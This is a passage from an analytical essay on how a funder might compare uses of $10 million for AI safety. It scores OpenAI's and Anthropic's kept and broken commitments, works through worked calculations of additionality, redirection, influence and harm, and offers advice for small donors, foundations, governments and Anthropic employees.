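A funder can start with commitments that were specific enough to check and costly enough to test the company, and score each one 0 if the company kept it, 0.5 if it kept only part or replaced it with something weaker, and 1 if it didn't deliver. Lists compiled by critics help to find cases. One example is "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog organisations collected concerns about OpenAI's governance and safety culture (Fortune, 2025). But watchdogs look for failures, so the funder has to add the promises a company kept.

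| Commitment | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: keep the option of merging with a safer rival | Microsoft gained the power to block mergers | 0.5 |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for Superalignment | The team received far less and closed within a year | 1 |
| OpenAI: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Narrower agreements in November 2026 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Openly withdrawn, with risk reports added | 0.5 |
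| Anthropic: publish risk reports | A report appeared in August 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | METR received it in October 2026 | 0 |

Three cases are too few to use alone, because OpenAI's average would be 0.67 and Anthropic's 0.17. The funder can combine them with a general guess about how much of a research project a fast-changing company cuts or diverts. If that guess is 0.3, and it counts as much as four commitments, then

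d = (4 × 0.3 + total score) / (4 + number of commitments)

This gives 1.7/7, or about 0.24, for Anthropic and 3.2/7, or about 0.46, for OpenAI. Someone who thinks Anthropic simply broke its promise to pause would score that promise 1, which raises Anthropic's d to 0.31. The difference between the companies depends on a few judgements, and Anthropic is five years younger, so it has had less time to disappoint people.

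The funder then has to adjust for the project. A promise to pause the whole company is much harder to keep than a promise to employ eight researchers. Work that makes products more reliable should get a lower d because managers want it, but that also means they would probably have paid for it anyway. Suppose a gift for such work has an additionality (a) of 0.05 and a d of 0.1, while a gift for research that might delay a release has an a of 0.3 and a d of 0.6. The part that is both new and completed is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the first gift and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the second, so the second is the better purchase even though its project is more likely to be cut.

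The discount should also grow with a project's length. If a company has a 15% chance of cancelling a project at the start of each year, the funder loses an expected 15% of a one-year project and 27% of a three-year one. The Superalignment team lasted about ten months, so a funder should ask for something useful within the first year.

These starting values assume a project of two or three years.

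| Support | d | Main reason for a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house work at Anthropic | 0.25 | A change in company priorities |
| In-house work at OpenAI | 0.45 | The same, with a worse record |
| Outside evaluation with deep access | 0.15 | The developer ends or narrows access |
| Independent research grant | 0.1 | The researcher takes another job |
| Training place | 0.05 | The programme changes direction |
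| Treaty verification or political advocacy | 0.05 | The organisation changes its aims |

The value for training is low because the cost per research-year (c) already allows for graduates who leave the field.

A funder should raise d for in-house work by about 0.1 for each of these signs:

- The senior person who defends the safety team's budget leaves, as Sutskever did.
- The company rewrites a commitment shortly before it would have to act on it.
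- Safety's share of research compute falls well below the 6% Anthropic reported, or the company stops reporting it.
- Revenue stalls while payments for computing capacity continue.
- The company dismisses safety staff in disputed circumstances, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

The funder can lower d by the same amount if the company delays an important release without pressure from an incident, or lets an outsider check its safety spending. If two of the warning signs appear within a few months, the funder should hold back the next payment until the company shows that the team still has its people and chips.

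## A worked comparison with numbers

We can now apply the full estimate to two uses of the $10 million, a gift to Anthropic restricted to safety research and grants to independent researchers. Every input except harm (h) is a starting value from above. A reasonable guess for h is 0.1, or a tenth of the research's value, because some safety research makes models more useful and so speeds up their development. For the gift to Anthropic, h is 0.05 higher because the gift lends the company credibility, assuming the donor is not well known.

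| Step | Gift to Anthropic | Independent research grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research-years bought (M / c) | $10 million / $1.3 million = 7.69 | $10 million / $500,000 = 20 |
| × additionality (a) | 7.69 × 0.08 = 0.615 | 20 × 0.82 = 16.4 |
| × quality (q) | 0.615 × 2 = 1.23 | 16.4 × 1 = 16.4 |
| × adoption (u) | 1.23 × 0.5 = 0.615 | 16.4 × 0.2 = 3.28 |
| × what survives redirection (1 − d) | 0.615 × 0.75 = 0.46 | 3.28 × 0.9 = 2.95 |
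| + influence (i) | 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.66 | 2.95 + 0.4 = 3.35 |
| − harm (h) | 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56 | 3.35 − 0.3 = 3.05 |

The grants are worth about five times as much as the gift. Almost all of the difference comes from additionality. If every dollar added new work on both sides, the product would be 5.8 for Anthropic and 3.6 for the grants, so funding the company's researchers would be the better choice.

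The comparison favors Anthropic in one respect. The $500,000 figure for a grant includes an adjustment for the 40% of grantees who would have found another safety job, but the $1.3 million figure includes no such adjustment for the people Anthropic hires. With the same adjustment, an in-house research-year costs about $2.2 million, and the product falls from 0.46 to 0.28.

How much confidence this lead deserves depends on the errors in the inputs. If the estimates of cost, additionality, quality and adoption for both options each have a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and their errors are independent, the grants' 6.4-to-1 lead in the product gives them about an 83% chance of actually being better. A 2-to-1 lead would give them only a 64% chance.

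The same steps give values for other purchases.

| Purchase | M / c | Product | i | h | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gift to Anthropic restricted to safety | 7.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Independent research grants | 20 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Training places, including graduates' later pay | 23 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Outside evaluation with deep access | 20 | 5.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
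| Anthropic shares | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, but the funder keeps the shares |

The evaluation figure assumes that a research-year costs $500,000 and that the developer supplies the model and the compute. It also sets a at 0.43, because other donors or the developers might have paid for the work. Evaluation still comes out ahead because the evaluators can study private models and the money goes to a nonprofit, which cannot divert it to a data centre.

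But $10 million can buy only a limited amount of evaluation at this rate. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI for four months. Funding all twelve for a full year would cost about $6 million. To use more than that, evaluators need more access, which only the developers can grant.

### What would reverse the result

With all other inputs fixed, a has to rise from 0.08 to about 0.51 for the gift to Anthropic to match the research grants. That means a roughly even chance that the company would not otherwise have done the work, which is implausible for a typical project but could be true of one that management has already turned down in writing. If the project's research-years are three times as valuable as assumed (q = 6), a only has to reach 0.17.

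No other factor can close the gap by itself without an extreme value. Even if Anthropic used every result and never cut a project, the product would be only 1.23. To close the gap through cost alone, an in-house research-year would have to cost about $200,000, less than half the lowest salary in the range for senior researchers.

The result could also change if the grants do worse than expected, possibly because of money from Anthropic's staff. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would draw roughly another $53 billion from the company's matching programme. If 5% of the combined sum reached AI safety over five years, the field would gain about $750 million a year, or 40% of its expected total for 2026.

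With that much new money, a for the grants could fall to 0.28, as in the pessimistic case above. The grants' product would then be 1.0, still twice Anthropic's. If u is also 0.1 instead of 0.2, the grants' product is 0.5 and the two options are equal. A funder who believes both lower values has little reason to prefer ordinary research grants, but could still look for projects that the new donors avoid.

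### Influence on both sides

The gift to Anthropic could also match the grants through influence, if i were about 2.7 instead of 0.2. By the same standards, one research-year that Anthropic funds itself is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the gift would have to cause about 3.6 extra research-years. At $1.3 million each, Anthropic would have to spend $4.7 million of its own money on them.

This $4.7 million is a small part of what Anthropic spends on safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says the 6% estimate covers 13–20 July. If research accounted for half of that spending, and that week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of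 compute in six months, or $540 million a year, not counting salaries. The $4.7 million is 0.9% of a cautious budget estimate of $500 million a year.

A 0.9% shift is small, but the gift has to cause it. If the chance that the gift affects the budget at all is 1%, the effect has to be about $470 million, which would nearly double the safety budget for a year. Anthropic has little reason to make such a change for a donor, since it reported $17.0 billion in revenue for the third quarter, or about $10 million every 80 minutes.

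The case for a gift to a developer this rich therefore depends on influence. The work the gift pays for is worth about half a benchmark research-year, and no plausible improvement in its quality changes the conclusion. A funder with a specific reason to expect influence, such as a founder's promise to match the gift with new safety spending, should put that promise in the agreement. Without such a reason, the money is better spent elsewhere.

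The same test applies to claims of influence through the field. Research grants pass easily because they are worth about 2.7 even if i is zero. Evaluation also keeps most of its value without any influence. A political campaign may add no research-years, so its influence has to be worth about 3 to compete with the grants.

Suppose a proposed law would make five developers spend another $20 million a year each on safety for three years, or $300 million in all. At $1.3 million per research-year, this pays for about 231 research-years. Some of the work would be paperwork, so let q be 1 rather than 2. With the same adoption and redirection as before, and an a of 0.91 for advocacy, the law is worth

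231 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.91 = 79 benchmark research-years

The campaign then matches the research grants if $10 million raises the chance of the law passing by about four percentage points. That gain may be realistic for a state bill with a committed sponsor and little money behind it. It is much less likely for a federal law that the industry opposes, as supporters of the New York primary candidate spent about $19 million and lost the race. A campaign can also provoke more lobbying, which raises h.

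### The same money in 2017, 2021 and 2026

The result for Anthropic would have been different if the recipient had been younger. The table applies the estimate to $10 million given at three different dates, using what a funder could reasonably have believed at each date. The inputs for 2017 and 2021 are rough judgements.

| Input | Young nonprofit laboratory, 2017 | New company's first round, 2021 | Listed company, late 2026 |
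| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of support | Gift restricted to safety, with a board seat | New shares | Gift restricted to safety |
| Cost per research-year (c) | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1.3 million |
| Additionality (a) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Quality (q) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Adoption (u) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Redirection (d) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Product | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Influence (i) | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
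| Harm (h) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Value** | **4.7** | **0.5** | **0.6** |

Additionality changes most, because a gift can free up only money that the recipient would have spent on the same purpose. Suppose the young laboratory planned to spend $3 million on safety. A restricted gift of $10 million can replace that $3 million, but the other $7 million must fund something new. If there is a 20% chance that another donor would have funded the expansion, $5.6 million of the $7 million is additional. If the laboratory also puts a fifth of the freed $3 million back into safety, the additional total is $6.2 million, so a is about 0.6. Anthropic's safety budget in 2026 is around 50 times the gift, so the whole gift can replace existing spending.

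The 2021 investor could not restrict the money to safety, because the money bought shares in the whole company. With a 70% chance that another investor would have provided the money instead, and a third of the company's spending going to safety, *a* is 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.1. The $10 million would have been about 8% of the first round, but it is less than 0.01% of the more than $107 billion that the public radio station WLRN reports for the 2026 offering and private sales together.

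Private access adds more to quality today than it did in 2017, when a university could still train models nearly as good as the best. Adoption was also harder to predict then, since nobody knew which laboratory's systems would matter. Redirection was a greater risk because young organisations change their plans, and often their legal form.

The table measures influence in each case as the chance of causing a change worth 100 benchmark research-years in use, such as saving a safety team of 33 people from closure for four years. The chance is 3% for a funder with a board seat in 2017, 1% for an early investor in 2021 and 0.2% for a donor today. The harm figures are the weakest in the table. A new frontier developer adds a competitor to the race, and the harm from that could be many times higher than 1.

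Open Philanthropy's actual grant in 2017 was unrestricted, so less of it added safety work. If OpenAI spent 20% of the money on safety and had an 80% chance of raising the money elsewhere, a was only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the product was 0.14. Nearly all of the expected value then came from the board seat, as Open Philanthropy said at the time. If the seat's chance of causing a large change was 0.5% instead of 3%, the benefits and harms roughly cancel out.

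The 4.7 for a restricted gift also does not show that a laboratory was the best choice in 2017. The field had few donors, so independent research was cheap and seldom had another source of money. At $200,000 per research-year, with an a of 0.9, a u of 0.1 and a d of 0.1, grants for that research would have been worth about 4 before counting influence and harm. The choice between the gift and the grants was close and depended on how much the funder expected from the seat.

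The 2021 investor's shares may have been worth more than anything the company did with the money. The earlier example, which assumed a one-in-20 chance of success, gave an expected $4 million in additional safety grants. At today's prices for independent research, that is worth about 1.4 benchmark research-years, which would raise the 2021 column from 0.5 to 1.9. A buyer in late 2026 cannot expect a similar return.

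### Dividing a budget

The estimate treats every dollar of a gift as equally productive, but a funder who keeps paying for the same kind of work eventually runs out of good projects. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed a rule of thumb for this, the law of logarithmic returns. In a field with many different problems, the benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of funding adds about the same amount. If R is the total funding and k measures how important the area is, then

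benefit = k × ln R + a constant, and one extra dollar adds k / R

The next dollar therefore does as much good in an area that already receives four times as much money only if that area is four times as important.

The evidence comes mostly from other fields. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern, though there may be other reasons. The rule works less well at the beginning and end of a field's life. One study of contributors to research fields found that returns in young fields follow a square root, so they diminish more slowly. Parts of AI safety are young enough for this to apply.

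The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose research on multi-agent safety receives $10 million a year and interpretability receives $30 million. The funder thinks doubling the money for interpretability would do twice as much good as doubling the money for multi-agent safety, so k is 20 for interpretability and 10 for multi-agent safety.

| Division of the $10 million | Gain in multi-agent safety | Gain in interpretability | Total |
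| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to interpretability | 0 | 20 × ln(40 / 30) = 5.8 | 5.8 |
| All to multi-agent safety | 10 × ln(20 / 10) = 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| $6.7 million and $3.3 million | 10 × ln(16.7 / 10) = 5.1 | 20 × ln(33.3 / 30) = 2.1 | 7.2 |

The best division leaves the areas with $16.7 million and $33.3 million, in proportion to their values of k, so that an extra dollar does as much good in either. This division is only 4% better than giving everything to multi-agent safety, so for a funder of this size, picking the right area matters more than finding the exact split.

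The comparison should use the funding each area will have, rather than what it has today. If new donors were about to bring multi-agent safety to $30 million, the two areas would have equal funding, and all of the $10 million should go to interpretability. A funder who ignores other donors' plans can therefore choose the wrong area even with the correct values of k.

Backing a single company also concentrates risk. If Anthropic has a 25% chance of dropping the supported work, a funder who gives it everything has a 25% chance of losing everything. With five independent recipients, each with the same 25% chance, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything is about 0.1%. Spreading the money also helps when the funder may have misjudged a recipient. A funder who trusts Anthropic's leaders too much will be wrong about a, u, d and i together, and the errors will all push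 the estimate in the same direction.

Recipients in the field also share some risks. If five nonprofits all study Anthropic's models, or all rely on its shareholders for money, they could all lose that access or income at once.

### Small donors, foundations, governments and employees

Someone with $20,000 to give should rule out giving to a developer almost immediately, because the gift is too small to influence the company and American donors generally cannot deduct gifts to a for-profit company. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, giving $10,000 to a company costs as much as giving about $15,400 to a nonprofit.

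Small donors also have little reason to spend weeks estimating q and u. They can give to a pooled fund or join a donor lottery, in which many people put in money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it all goes. Each person's expected giving stays the same, but the winner has enough money to justify careful research. A small donor who knows a good researcher may do better still by funding that researcher directly. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $20,000 pays for about three and a half weeks of work, which can keep someone in the field until a larger grant arrives.

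Politics is unusual in that small donors can matter as much as rich ones. US law caps each person's direct gifts to a federal candidate at a few thousand dollars and bars charities from supporting candidates. Wealthy donors can still spend without limit through independent groups, so small donors can match them only in direct gifts to candidates.

A large foundation has to think more about diminishing returns and its effect on other donors. If returns are logarithmic, adding $500 million to a field that receives $1.8 billion would make the last dollar about 22% less productive than the first, which is a modest loss. Staff may be a tighter limit. Coefficient's technical team managed $47 million per investigator in one year, and at that rate the foundation would need about 11 investigators. It could reasonably spend the first part of its budget on hiring them.

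Such a foundation also has the best chance of any funder of making a useful deal with a developer. It can ask for a list of rejected safety projects and offer to pay for the part the company considers unprofitable. But its reputation influences others, so the harm from endorsing the company is larger, and it should keep the right to criticise the company in public.

Governments can change the inputs for everyone else. If a law required developers to fix the serious problems that evaluators confirm, u for outside evaluation might rise from 0.35 to 0.7. The product for a $10 million evaluation grant would then double from 5.1 to 10.2, no matter who paid. A government can also demand access that a donor has to request. Paying for a rich developer's safety research is therefore a poor use of public money, unless the government needs a specific result and buys it under a contract. The main risk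 on the public side is that a new government can close an institute or repeal a law.

Anthropic's donation match changes the calculation for employees who give away shares. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. With the higher match, $10 million in shares becomes $40 million for charities. At the rate for research grants, that is worth about 12 benchmark research-years, before allowing for diminishing returns. Giving the money back to their employer would make no sense, and employees who want to influence the company can do more through their jobs.

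After pledging the shares, the employee still has to decide when to give and to whom. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering. The price fell from $97.17 at the close of the first trading day to $87.64 two trading days later, which would have reduced a $10 million pledge to about $9 million. Selling the shares soon after the restriction ends protects the charities from a further fall.

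Some staff already have cash from an earlier sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* They can give before the larger sums arrive in 2027, when *a* is likely to be higher. Others can tell a nonprofit now what they intend to give, so that it can start recruiting. Staff should also consider funding work that Anthropic and its shareholders have reasons to avoid, because their colleagues will probably fund the rest.

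### Errors in combining the factors

The estimate can be wrong even when each input looks reasonable, for example if a funder counts the same loss under both adoption and redirection. If the funder has already lowered u to account for finished work that a developer ignores, raising d from 0.25 to 0.4 because of the same cases wrongly reduces the product by another 20%.

The cost per research-year and additionality can overlap in the same way. If the $500,000 already allows for grantees who would have found another safety job, lowering a from 0.82 to 0.49 for the same reason would count them twice and cut the product from 2.95 to 1.76.

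Leaving out other people's money has the opposite effect. Training alone costs $126,000 per additional research-year, so $10 million seems to buy 79 research-years rather than 23. But employers and their donors would have to pay about $24 million in salaries and research costs, and some of that money would otherwise have supported other safety work.

Averages mislead about both costs and benefits. If a programme spends $10 million on 200 places, each place costs $50,000 on average. But if $4 million of this goes on rent and permanent staff, one more place costs only $30,000, until the programme fills its building and needs another. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure of benefit only if work not done now could never be done later. If a grant only brings a result forward, its benefit is at most the value of having that result sooner.

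The last mistake is to assume that a precise result is accurate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a university student's calculation from 2026, concluded that one early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to global health charities. It used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate had been 25%, about 33 times as high. The student added a correction and said that other numbers were probably wrong too.

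Correcting that figure would make safety work look far better, but the answer would still be unreliable. The student guessed the 30% chance that the researcher was not replaceable, and took the assumed benefit of doubling the field's research from a forum comment. The model also left out the possibility that safety research does harm, as one reader objected. The 0.56 and 3.05 here are uncertain too, so a funder should read them as "about half" and "about three". If swapping one guess for an equally reasonable one changes which option wins, the funder should investigate that input before sending the money.
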